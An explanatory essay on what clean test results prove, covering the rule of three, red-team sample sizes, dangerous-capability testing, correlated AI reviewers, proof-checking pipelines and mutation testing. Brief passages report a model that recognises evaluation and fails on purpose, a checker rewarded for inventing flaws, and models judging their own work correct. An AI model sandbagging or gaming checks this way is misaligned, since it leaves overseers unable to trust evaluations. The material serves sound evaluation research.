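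Even if a check has a high detection probability, passing it is no evidence of correctness if the check flags correct work just as often. A reviewer that rejects 95 percent of faulty programs and 95 percent of correct ones has a ratio of 1. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6, given only the bug report, left botched repairs alone about as often as finished ones, for a ratio of 1.09.

The rule also gives a limit for the Claude reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested on Django patches. None of them had a detection probability above 55 percent. At the base rate of 16.7 percent, a reviewer that reached 55 percent and never rejected a correct patch would still be wrong about roughly 8 percent of the patches it approved. False rejections would raise that figure.

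The three-line argument with "probably" in it can fail even when both premises are true. For example, a new tax module of several thousand lines that nobody has ever run might have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one fault. If the stronger check, which has a detection probability of 95 percent, finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still about 85 percent. The argument needs another premise about the base rate of faults.

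If an alarm would raise the chance of a problem, a clean result must lower it, so the popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is literally false. The chance of a problem before a check is the average of the chances after each possible result, weighted by how often each result occurs. With the weaker check, an alarm occurs in a quarter of cases and raises the chance of a problem from 30 to 72 percent, so a clean result has to lower it for the average to be 30. But the drop can be negligible, and to that extent the slogan is right. Fossils form so rarely that failing to find one of an intermediate species is hardly any evidence that the species never lived.

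### No failures in a series of trials

Often nobody knows how likely a check is to detect a problem, but every trial in a series has gone well. Surgeons are in this position when they report a run of operations without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of what is now usually called the rule of three, a simple formula that James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand had published in 1983. If nothing went wrong in n trials, and n is more than 30, the upper 95 percent limit for the failure rate is 3/n.

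If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would produce n clean trials in a row less than 5 percent of the time.

The limit is 0.6 percent for the agent that recomputed five hundred discounted invoices and found every total correct. If the shop sends out 40,000 such invoices a month, that result is compatible with up to 240 wrong ones.

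*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* revisits one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, in which none of 167 patients had a reaction and the old rate had been 1.5 per thousand. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the reaction rate of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old rate. Even at the old rate, a series of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78 percent of the time, so this result was likely whether or not there had been an improvement.

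The same paper criticises using the upper limit in later calculations as if it were an estimate. People do this to be cautious, but it can backfire. Suppose an old program has run 100 times without failing, which gives an upper limit of 3 percent, and its proposed replacement has failed 10 times in 1,000 runs, or 1 percent. Comparing 3 with 1 favours the replacement, although the old program has never failed, because the 3 is a worst case and the 1 is a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same objection and adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. The Bayesian remedy is to use all the available information, including what was known before the trials, and to work with the whole range of plausible rates. This is better when there is good prior information. When there is little, the limit has the advantage that people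 with different prior beliefs will calculate the same one.

### Clean red-team runs

When AI developers report on a model's safety, they rely on series of tests that found no problem. In a red-team test, people or programs try to provoke harmful output from the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence of safety a run without any harmful output provides. Its main example is a run of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection.

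No harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper 95 percent limit of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. Now suppose that the harm in question is rare. The worry is that it occurs once in a thousand prompts, and a rate of half that would be acceptable. A model with the higher rate p₁ gets through n prompts cleanly with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ, and one with the lower rate p₀ does so with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is therefore

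[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. The worse model would show no failures 59 percent of the time, and the better one 77 percent. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance of the higher failure rate at about 44 percent, only slightly below the original 50.

The choice of comparison matters because two models whose rates differ only by half are hard to tell apart. If the alternative to a rate of one in a thousand is a model that never produces the harm, the likelihood ratio is 0.59, and the chance that the model has the one-in-a-thousand rate falls from 50 to 37 percent. That is a larger drop, but few people would approve a model on that evidence.

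The same 520 prompts are quite informative about common harms. If the rates to compare are 1 percent and half a percent, a completely clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.073, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 7 percent. Kaur calls the largest shift that one result can produce, for a given testing budget, the evidential ceiling. A fixed set of prompts can provide no more reassurance than a completely clean run would, and relabelling or averaging the same outputs cannot raise that ceiling.

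Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts needed to support a claim, which can be calculated before the test is run. The table lists this number for harms of four different frequencies, assuming that the prompts are independent and none produces harmful output. In the rows about odds, the alternative is again a model with half the rate.

| What a clean run would show | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
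|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A sample of any size gives an upper limit, but for a harm as rare as one in ten thousand, the 520 prompts can give nothing more. Kaur recommends that developers state the limit in such cases instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs. How far the odds must shift depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most anyone can feasibly run, and even that many would not halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000.

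Kaur defends clean runs against people who think them worthless, but one of her arguments is easy to misread. At a harm rate of 1 percent, she calculates, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful output. Both results are evidence of a lower rate, though, because a model with a 1 percent rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. By her formulas, the two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only for harm rates between about one in 375 and one in 750. For rarer harms, the single harmful output is the stronger evidence.

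Besides adding prompts, testers can strengthen the result by using a better testing procedure. The formula works for any procedure if the two harm rates are replaced by the procedure's chances of succeeding against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. For a single trial, this gives the same ratio as for the invoice check. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign that would break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones has a ratio of one ninth when it fails. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that for a one-in-a-thousand harm. If the campaign would instead break 85 percent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the original campaign. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get because measuring them requires trials on models known to be unsafe and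 on models known to be acceptable.

### Similar prompts and unfamiliar inputs

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Red-team prompts rarely are, because people write them from templates and then paraphrase them. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation of results within a family.

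With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 0.57 to roughly 2 percent. If all the prompts in each family passed or failed together, there would be only about 21 independent trials and a limit of 13 percent. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Similarly, a hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last answer count as one trial, and five reviews by the same model don't count as five independent reviews.

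Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, recorded four harmful cases in 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate per response. In nine such documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harms and trials, and no information about how similar the prompts were.

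The assumption that test inputs resemble real use is harder to satisfy, because a larger sample doesn't help. Recomputing all of last month's invoices could not have exposed the gift-card error, because no order that month combined a gift card with a discount. The upper limit applies only to orders like last month's.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another collection, HarmBench, to 9,089 questions that people had actually put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This counts less against the benchmarks than it seems to, because they are supposed to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. It is unknown whether the prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

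More tests can help a tester who wants a guarantee that holds in several environments at once, provided that the tests cover the differences between those environments. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski find in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that the number of tests required depends on the statistical distance between the environments. A developer who has tested an agent only on small Python projects would need few further tests to cover similar projects, but many more to cover a bank's mainframe.

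People outside computing also apply a finding of no problem to cases it didn't cover. In 1987, after a 15-year study in France and a review of the world literature, researchers concluded that scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, does not pass to humans. Cummings considers this a well-founded argument from ignorance, because the body of knowledge was closed and the search was exhaustive. British scientists then relied heavily on the conclusion, by analogy, when they assessed the risk from BSE, a similar disease in cattle. BSE did infect people, and some of them died, even though the conclusion about scrapie may well have been right.

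### Calling a capability absent

Developers and regulators often want to know whether a model has some dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting security holes. One success shows that it does. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, define precisely when a tester can conclude that it doesn't. The tester first sets a threshold, say success in 1 percent of attempts, and assumes that the model reaches it. The tester may call the ability absent, meaning that the true success rate is below the threshold, only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

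To conclude that a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of error, a tester needs 299 attempts that all fail, according to Kaur's table. If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs 473 in total. A hundred failures in a row are not enough, because a model with a 1 percent success rate would produce them 37 percent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several well-known ones were too small to support the claims made about them.

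A test can also be too small to reliably clear a model whose success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand, a tenth of the threshold, would still succeed at least once in 299 attempts about 26 percent of the time, and so fail a test that allows no successes. Running more attempts and allowing a few successes reduces that risk. To limit the number of attempts, the tester can update the likelihood ratio after each one and stop as soon as it is decisive either way. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average.

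Testing many capabilities requires stronger evidence for each. If a model had twenty dangerous abilities and each test had a 5 percent chance of missing one, the chance of missing at least one would be 64 percent, assuming independent tests. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error for each test by twenty. At a 1 percent threshold, each capability then requires 597 attempts without a success instead of 299.

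Developers need to set a threshold before they see the results, and they have not always published one. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* looks at OpenAI's report on its 2025 model o3, which matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its models were not quite able to help novices create known biological threats, without explaining how it reached that judgment or which results would have changed it.

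Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing can show what a model can do but never what it cannot do, because nobody can tell whether the testers brought out its full ability. For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a type of memory fault, in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

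The absence of a problem can be shown when every possibility can be checked. Suppose the invoice program handles single items priced from one cent to 200 euros, with discounts in whole percentages from 1 to 99. That makes 1.98 million combinations. A computer can check every one against an independent calculation, and if they all match, no rounding error exists in that range. The objection that absence can never be shown has force when there are too many possibilities to list, as there are with a language model and everything people might connect to it.

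Even then, the GPT-4 Turbo example undermines only the first premise of the argument. The early testers had measured the success rate with one set of tools, and the measurement may have been accurate for that set. It was misleading only as an estimate of what the model could do with any tools at all, because a test with poor tools had little chance of revealing that. More attempts with the same tools would have reduced the statistical error without correcting the error caused by the poor tools.

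Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle. If the danger is that people will misuse a model, testers only need to be better than those people at drawing out its abilities, for example because only the testers can retrain it. A claim such as "below 1 percent, with these tools and this budget" can then be useful, as long as there is a separate argument that no likely attacker has better ones. That argument no longer holds once somebody publishes a better method or the model's weights leak.

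The exception does not cover a model that acts on its own and recognises when it is being tested, because such a model could fail on purpose. Kaur points out that this also undermines the usual way of measuring detection probability, since a procedure may work well on a cooperative reference model and badly on one that hides its abilities. The first premise would then look well supported but be false, and more clean results would add no evidence that there is no problem.

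## What repeated checks by AI reviewers add

Many systems accept work after an AI reviewer has checked it several times and found no fault. Ten clean reviews would be much stronger evidence than one if the reviewer's misses were independent, but misses by the same model rarely are. Mathematical proofs are a good way to measure how much repeated reviews add, because a flaw can be hard to find, but experts can usually agree on it once someone points it out.

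### Sixty-four passes for one proof

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and also checks them. Improving the checker required a steady supply of proofs with known verdicts, and grading by experts was slow. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore had the model label new proofs itself:

1. The model writes n independent analyses of a proof. Each lists any issues and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
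2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the model makes m further assessments of whether the issue is real and justifies the score. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no legitimate issue survives, the proof receives a 1, meaning "correct".
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

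Step 2 addresses a weakness in the training, where a checker rewarded only for predicting the right score can earn full marks on a flawed proof even if it invents the flaw it reports. Confirming a reported issue is also easier than finding one. Repeating the analysis reduces missed problems, and the second check limits the false rejections that repetition would otherwise cause. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Even so, the label "correct" means only that the procedure found no problem.

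For the hardest problems, the system also used the checks to decide when to stop. It started with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones in response to the objections. It continued until one proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

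The checks were clearly useful, but it is less clear what 64 passes prove. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, so the checker accepts correct proofs. Somebody relying on the label needs to know how many of the proofs that pass are wrong. Shao and colleagues address this only by saying that the model "typically" identified the real issues in its unsuccessful attempts, and the three contests contained just 24 problems.

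The researchers also noticed that a model asked to write a proof and judge it in the same reply tended to call it correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws, so they rewarded the model for admitting faults. The tendency is widespread. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models had an average blind spot of 64.5 percent for errors in their own output, compared with the same errors in somebody else's text. Using a fresh conversation may not remove the problem entirely. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 misjudged 28.9 percent of solutions written by o3, compared with 23.3 and 16.9 percent of those from two other sources. That suggests a bias towards familiar reasoning, though o3's solutions may have been harder to grade.

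### Why passes do not multiply

If each check independently misses a flaw half the time, ten checks all miss it about once in a thousand cases. By the same arithmetic, 64 checks would miss it once in 18 quintillion. Now suppose that one flaw in ten is invisible to the model, which catches each of the others half the time. The share of flawed proofs that pass k checks is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ

The chance that a flawed proof passes every check is 10.1 percent after ten checks and never falls below 10 percent, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't fall below 0.1. If 30 percent of proofs were flawed to begin with, at least 4 percent of those that pass will be flawed, however often the model repeats the check.

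This matters even if each check has some chance of catching every flaw. Suppose each check catches 90 percent of easy flaws and 10 percent of hard ones, and half of all flaws are hard. The first check catches half of all flaws. Nine in ten of the remaining flaws are hard, so the second check catches only 18 percent of them. After ten checks, 17 percent of the flawed proofs have passed every time, compared with 0.1 percent if the checks were independent.

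Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. If each check misses a given flaw with probability q, all k checks miss it with probability qᵏ, and the overall miss rate is the average of qᵏ over all flaws. That average is larger than the kth power of the average q unless every flaw is equally hard to see. In Han's example, half of the answers are initially wrong. Each check catches 70 percent of the wrong answers, never rejects a correct one, and has a correlation of 0.3 with any other check of the same wrong answer.

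| Checks passed | Wrong answers among those accepted, if checks were independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Assuming that the checks are independent understates the failures by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. These figures are calculated from invented values, but a developer can measure the correlation in a real system by running the check twice on work known to be wrong and counting how often both runs miss the same fault. The work has to come from the model whose output the system will check, since planted or borrowed errors may be easier to detect. Two runs per item are enough to estimate the correlation. The lowest miss rate that repeated checks can reach is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the flaws that pass almost every time.

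Revising work until it passes can make matters worse, because each round removes the flaws the checker can detect and leaves the ones it can't. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, describe an extreme case involving the system from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). In that system, one copy of a model writes a proof, another reports its faults, and the first revises the proof until it passes five times in a row. Other researchers ran the system on 30 hard olympiad problems. It produced solutions with five perfect grades for 28 of them, but most of those solutions were completely wrong.

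Dang and colleagues attribute these passes to a loophole in the checker's instructions. In the one false pass they found in their own run, the solution stated that it had proved two partial results but not the final step. The checker's task was to find errors in the text, and an honest partial proof may not contain any. If they are right, all five checks used the same wrong specification, and adding a sixth would not have corrected it.

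Their remedy is to take a doubtful step out of the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model as a separate problem. One copy tries to prove the statement and another tries to disprove it, and neither sees the argument that made it look plausible. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55 percent on the 30 problems. Without this step, it scored 34.3 percent, even with a large computing budget for extra attempts and checks.

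### Panels of different models

A panel of different models, which might have different blind spots, does better than one model asked repeatedly, but not by much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 test items, or 5.1 percent. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) calculates how many independent judges such a panel is equivalent to, using the same correction as for similar red-team prompts. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

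The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when their verdict was unanimous. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore helps, but most of the correlation remains. It may also help less as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

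A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but voting did not show which one.

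Han advises changing the source of evidence, for example by using an outside tool, instead of adding similar checks. For mathematics, a machine-checked proof is the strongest option where one is available.

### Any objection, or a majority

When reviews of the same work disagree, the system needs a rule for combining them. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof if any review finds a flaw. A majority rule rejects it only if more than half do. The table compares the two rules for nine reviews, treated as independent to keep the arithmetic simple. Each review has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw in a wrong proof and a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a correct one.

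| Rule | Wrong proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of nine | 10% | under 0.01% |
| Any objection among nine | 96% | 37% |

The any-objection rule misses fewer flaws but causes more false rejections. The majority rule almost eliminates false rejections here, but it misses more flaws than a single review would, because the reviews that miss a flaw outvote the few that find it. It would help with an obvious flaw. If each review had a 70 percent chance of finding the flaw, a majority of nine would reject the proof 90 percent of the time. Overall, Huang and colleagues found majority voting almost useless for checking proofs, presumably because most reviews miss the flaws that matter most.

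In the best version tested of the any-objection rule, the AI reviewer reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first objection. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, this reduced GPT-5-mini's rate of missed errors from about 34 to 18 percent but raised its rate of false rejections from 8 to 15 percent.

Some of those false rejections were mistakes by the people who graded the benchmark. The researchers reviewed a sample by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had identified a critical error in eight of the ten "correct" proofs it rejected. GPT-5 had identified a critical error in nine of 20, and its objections to another nine were real but minor. For the small model Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The any-objection rule is therefore much safer with a model that rarely raises false objections.

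The benefit of each extra review also depends on how difficult the work is. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran up to eight reviews and kept every objection. On contest proofs, this found around 90 percent of the errors. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, all eight reviews together missed about 40 percent of the known errors. On research-level proofs graded by expert referees, one ordinary review by GPT-5.5 found 54 percent of the errors, and repeating it found hardly any more.

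Barkallah and colleagues got more from changing what each review looks at. They have a model rewrite the proof as short modules, each stating its premises and conclusion, and then check each module separately. In one olympiad proof, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is false for a set containing 1 and −2. Placing the two statements side by side exposes the gap. On the refereed proofs, one round found 66 percent of the 24 errors and repeated rounds found 71 percent, a difference of only about one error.

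Requiring a proof to pass every review can eventually make passing them all evidence that the proof is wrong. Suppose a fifth of wrong proofs always pass, the rest pass each review half the time, and correct proofs pass each review 90 percent of the time. After five reviews, 59 percent of correct proofs and 22.5 percent of wrong ones have passed every time, a wrong-to-correct likelihood ratio of 0.38. After 20 reviews, the figures are 12 and 20 percent, a ratio of 1.6, so a proof that passes all 20 is more likely to be wrong than before anyone checked it. Han shows that another review helps only while the surviving correct proofs are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong ones.

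The choice of rule depends on what happens to rejected work. In the system that Dang and colleagues built, a false rejection only triggers another attempt, so they prefer a strict checker that rejects 26.1 percent of good solutions and passes 17.2 percent of bad ones. A more lenient checker that could consult the official solution rejected 6.2 percent of good solutions but passed 31.7 percent of bad ones. Although it matched human grades much better, they expect it to be worse at deciding when to stop. An agent that edits working code after every objection faces a different tradeoff, because each false rejection can lead to a needless change.

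### Finding an error and validating it

False rejections are also harmful when the work may be a discovery and few people can check it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, about half of them unverified. OpenAI withdrew three within days over a sign error and revised fourteen, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), Nie, Ye and colleagues therefore set a limit on false rejections, usually 5 percent, and ask how many wrong proofs a method can reject within that limit. They report false rejections as the "false negative rate" and the detection probability as the "true negative rate".

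Their baseline has a model judge the whole proof 16 times and rejects the proof if enough votes are against it. At the 5 percent limit, the fairly weak model gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4 percent of the wrong solutions in Putnam100 (contest problems) and 35.9 percent in FirstProof-Eval (research problems). Rejecting a proof after any single objection exceeded even a 10 percent limit on both sets. Rejecting only by unanimous vote stayed within 5 percent but caught just 19.7 percent of the wrong solutions in Putnam100 and 29.8 percent in FirstProof-Eval.

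More votes didn't help in a separate comparison, where going from 16 to 64 changed the rejection rate from 41.4 to 39.7 percent on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6 percent on FirstProof-Eval. Extra votes estimate more precisely how often the model objects to a particular proof, but they don't change which proofs it objects to. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The alternative, OSVerify, separates the search for errors from the judgment of each one:

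1. A model splits the solution into halves and usually quarters. It searches the whole and each part for specific errors, with the full text always in view.
2. A second step takes one proposed error at a time and votes 16 times on whether it is substantial, minor or not real.
3. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any of its proposed errors received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a set threshold.

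The first step can apply the any-objection principle freely because the second step removes most of the bad objections. With the same model and the same limit, OSVerify rejected 70.4 percent of the wrong solutions in Putnam100 and 58.0 percent in FirstProof-Eval. The share of wrong solutions missed fell from about 62 to 30 percent in Putnam100 and from 64 to 42 percent in FirstProof-Eval. Training the model that does the second step raised the rejection rates to 89.6 and 62.3 percent.

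The sets are small. Putnam100 has 58 wrong and 50 correct solutions, and FirstProof-Eval has 59 wrong and 35 correct. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure the result. They ran a stricter test for Putnam100, setting the threshold on 100 other correct solutions. In that test, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and two of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected no solutions, because at least two of the 100 correct solutions had received 16 votes out of 16 against them, so even a unanimous vote was not a safe reason to reject.

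Nie and colleagues then used stronger models to run OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. In each one, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and experts confirmed them. The main results still hold after corrections, so whether the earlier checks missed a problem depends on whether the specification covers the written arguments or only the main theorems. Since every paper had a mistake, this test can't measure how often OSVerify would report mistakes in a flawless paper.

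OSVerify also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, as had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review.

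## Showing that the check could have failed

Nie and colleagues could count the wrong solutions that OSVerify missed because they already knew which solutions were wrong. An agent checking one program has no collection of known wrong solutions, but it can usually make a small one. A positive control is a case known to contain a problem, used to show that a check can find it.

For the invoices, the obvious control is the March version of the program, which the customer complained about. The agent restores it in a separate folder and recomputes the same kind of discounted totals. If the check reports wrong totals for the March version and none for the current one, the clean result is good evidence that the rounding fault is gone. If the March version passes too, the check can't detect this fault, so its clean result for the current version doesn't show that the fault is gone. The control also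 exposes mistakes that the agent might not think to look for, such as a test runner that skipped the test without reporting it.

An agent that follows the steps in a bug report and sees no bug can't tell whether the bug is gone or it followed the steps wrongly. It can find out by running the same steps on the version before the fix. The agents in FixedBench could have done this, since the latest commit was the fix.

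Catching one planted fault shows only that the check can find that fault. Estimating the detection probability takes many planted faults. By the same calculation as for clean runs, catching 10 out of 10 supports a detection probability of at least 74 percent for faults of that kind, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a detection probability of at least 95 percent at the same confidence takes 59 out of 59. The tester also needs cases known to be correct, because a check that flags everything would catch every planted fault.

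### Two drugs that look equally good

Suppose researchers compare a new painkiller with an established one, and both groups of patients report the same relief. The new drug may work as well as the old one, or the pain may have faded by itself within a day, in which case sugar pills would have produced the same result. The trial lacks assay sensitivity, which FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline on drug trials, defines as the ability to tell a treatment that works from one that works less well or not at all. The European regulator still lists the guideline as current on its page, EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

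The harm from poor assay sensitivity depends on what the researchers hope to show. An insensitive trial finds no difference between treatments, which is a setback for researchers who hope to show that a drug beats a placebo but the desired result for those who hope to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. Agents face the same asymmetry. A careless test that misses a bug won't help an agent prove that the bug exists, but it will let the agent conclude that the bug is gone.

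Researchers can argue for assay sensitivity indirectly by showing that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that they ran this trial the same way, with patients taking their medicine and few dropping out. For some conditions, they can't make the first half of this argument. According to the FDA, nobody doubts that the standard drugs for depression or seasonal allergies work, but well-run trials often fail to show that they beat a placebo. An agent's check can fall short on the second half, because a good record on earlier bugs doesn't guarantee that today's run was done properly.

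The direct method is to add a third group of patients who get a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo in the same trial, the trial can distinguish a working drug from a useless one, so the new drug's similarity to the established one is evidence that it works too. The guideline calls the established drug an "active" or "positive" control, but without a placebo group to compare it with, that drug can't show that the trial is able to detect an effect.

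In a comparison at Microsoft, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, had AI models turn written rules for routing customer calls into executable workflows. Another model graded the results on 635 rules. The researchers wanted to show that a cheaper model, GPT-5.3-chat, could match GPT-5.2 when it used their new method. The scores were 80.6 and 79.8 percent, and the pair passed an equivalence test, which can show that a difference lies within a margin in both directions, at a margin of five points. GPT-4.1 served as something like a third group, showing that a model could fail the test. Its best score was 8.4 points below that of GPT-5.2, and it did not pass.

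The pair's failure to pass the equivalence test proves little by itself. The test never passes a pair whose measured difference exceeds the margin, and the researchers didn't know beforehand that these models differed, since they learned of the 8.4-point difference from the same data. The measured difference is more informative, because a grader that couldn't tell good workflows from bad ones would have given both models about the same score. A stricter control would be to deliberately spoil one in ten of GPT-5.2's correct workflows. That should lower its score by about eight points, and the researchers would know the size of the drop before running the test.

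### Counting the planted faults that tests catch

Developers usually write tests to confirm that a program does what it should, but *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that such tests do not prove that incorrect code would fail them. Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, addresses this by planting faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines a mutant as killed if at least one test produces a different output on it than on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

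Suppose a tool makes 50 mutants of the invoice program and the tests kill 36. A developer looks at the 14 survivors and finds that four print the same invoices as the original. One of the four applies the discount when it is zero or more instead of more than zero, and subtracting a discount of zero changes nothing. No test could catch these equivalent mutants, so the developer leaves them out, and the score is 36 out of 46.

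| Part of the program | Planted faults | Caught | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding and discounts | 34 | 33 | 97% |
| Gift cards | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Whole program | 46 | 36 | 78% |

Passing tests are strong evidence against a rounding fault of this kind, but they only lower the odds of a gift-card fault to about three quarters of what they were. The overall score doesn't show this large difference. Surviving mutants also show which tests are missing. For example, if a mutant that gives free delivery only above 50 euros, instead of from 50 euros, survives, then no test has an order of exactly 50 euros.

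Counting the lines of code that the tests run doesn't show whether the tests would catch a fault. A test that prints every kind of invoice and checks only that the program doesn't crash may run every line and still miss every wrong total. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found the same problem in systems of several cooperating agents, where tests with high coverage did not necessarily catch a high share of the planted faults. Those faults included a tool that returns an error and a policy that a developer has quietly relaxed.

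Tests written by agents can do badly on this measure. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), the tests that OpenAI's Sol wrote from a detailed specification scored only 25.5 percent. When Sol was given the developers' own documentation instead, which is often brief and incomplete, it wrote 40 percent fewer tests and scored 4 percent. Mutation scores stayed low even when agents had access to a working reference program. Agents commonly tested the core functions but left out edge cases and combinations of inputs. In one case, Sol's tests used a single input file and missed a fault that needed two to show up. When an agent wrote the tests itself, "all tests pass" is therefore weak support for a no-change claim unless the agent also reports how many planted faults the tests catch.

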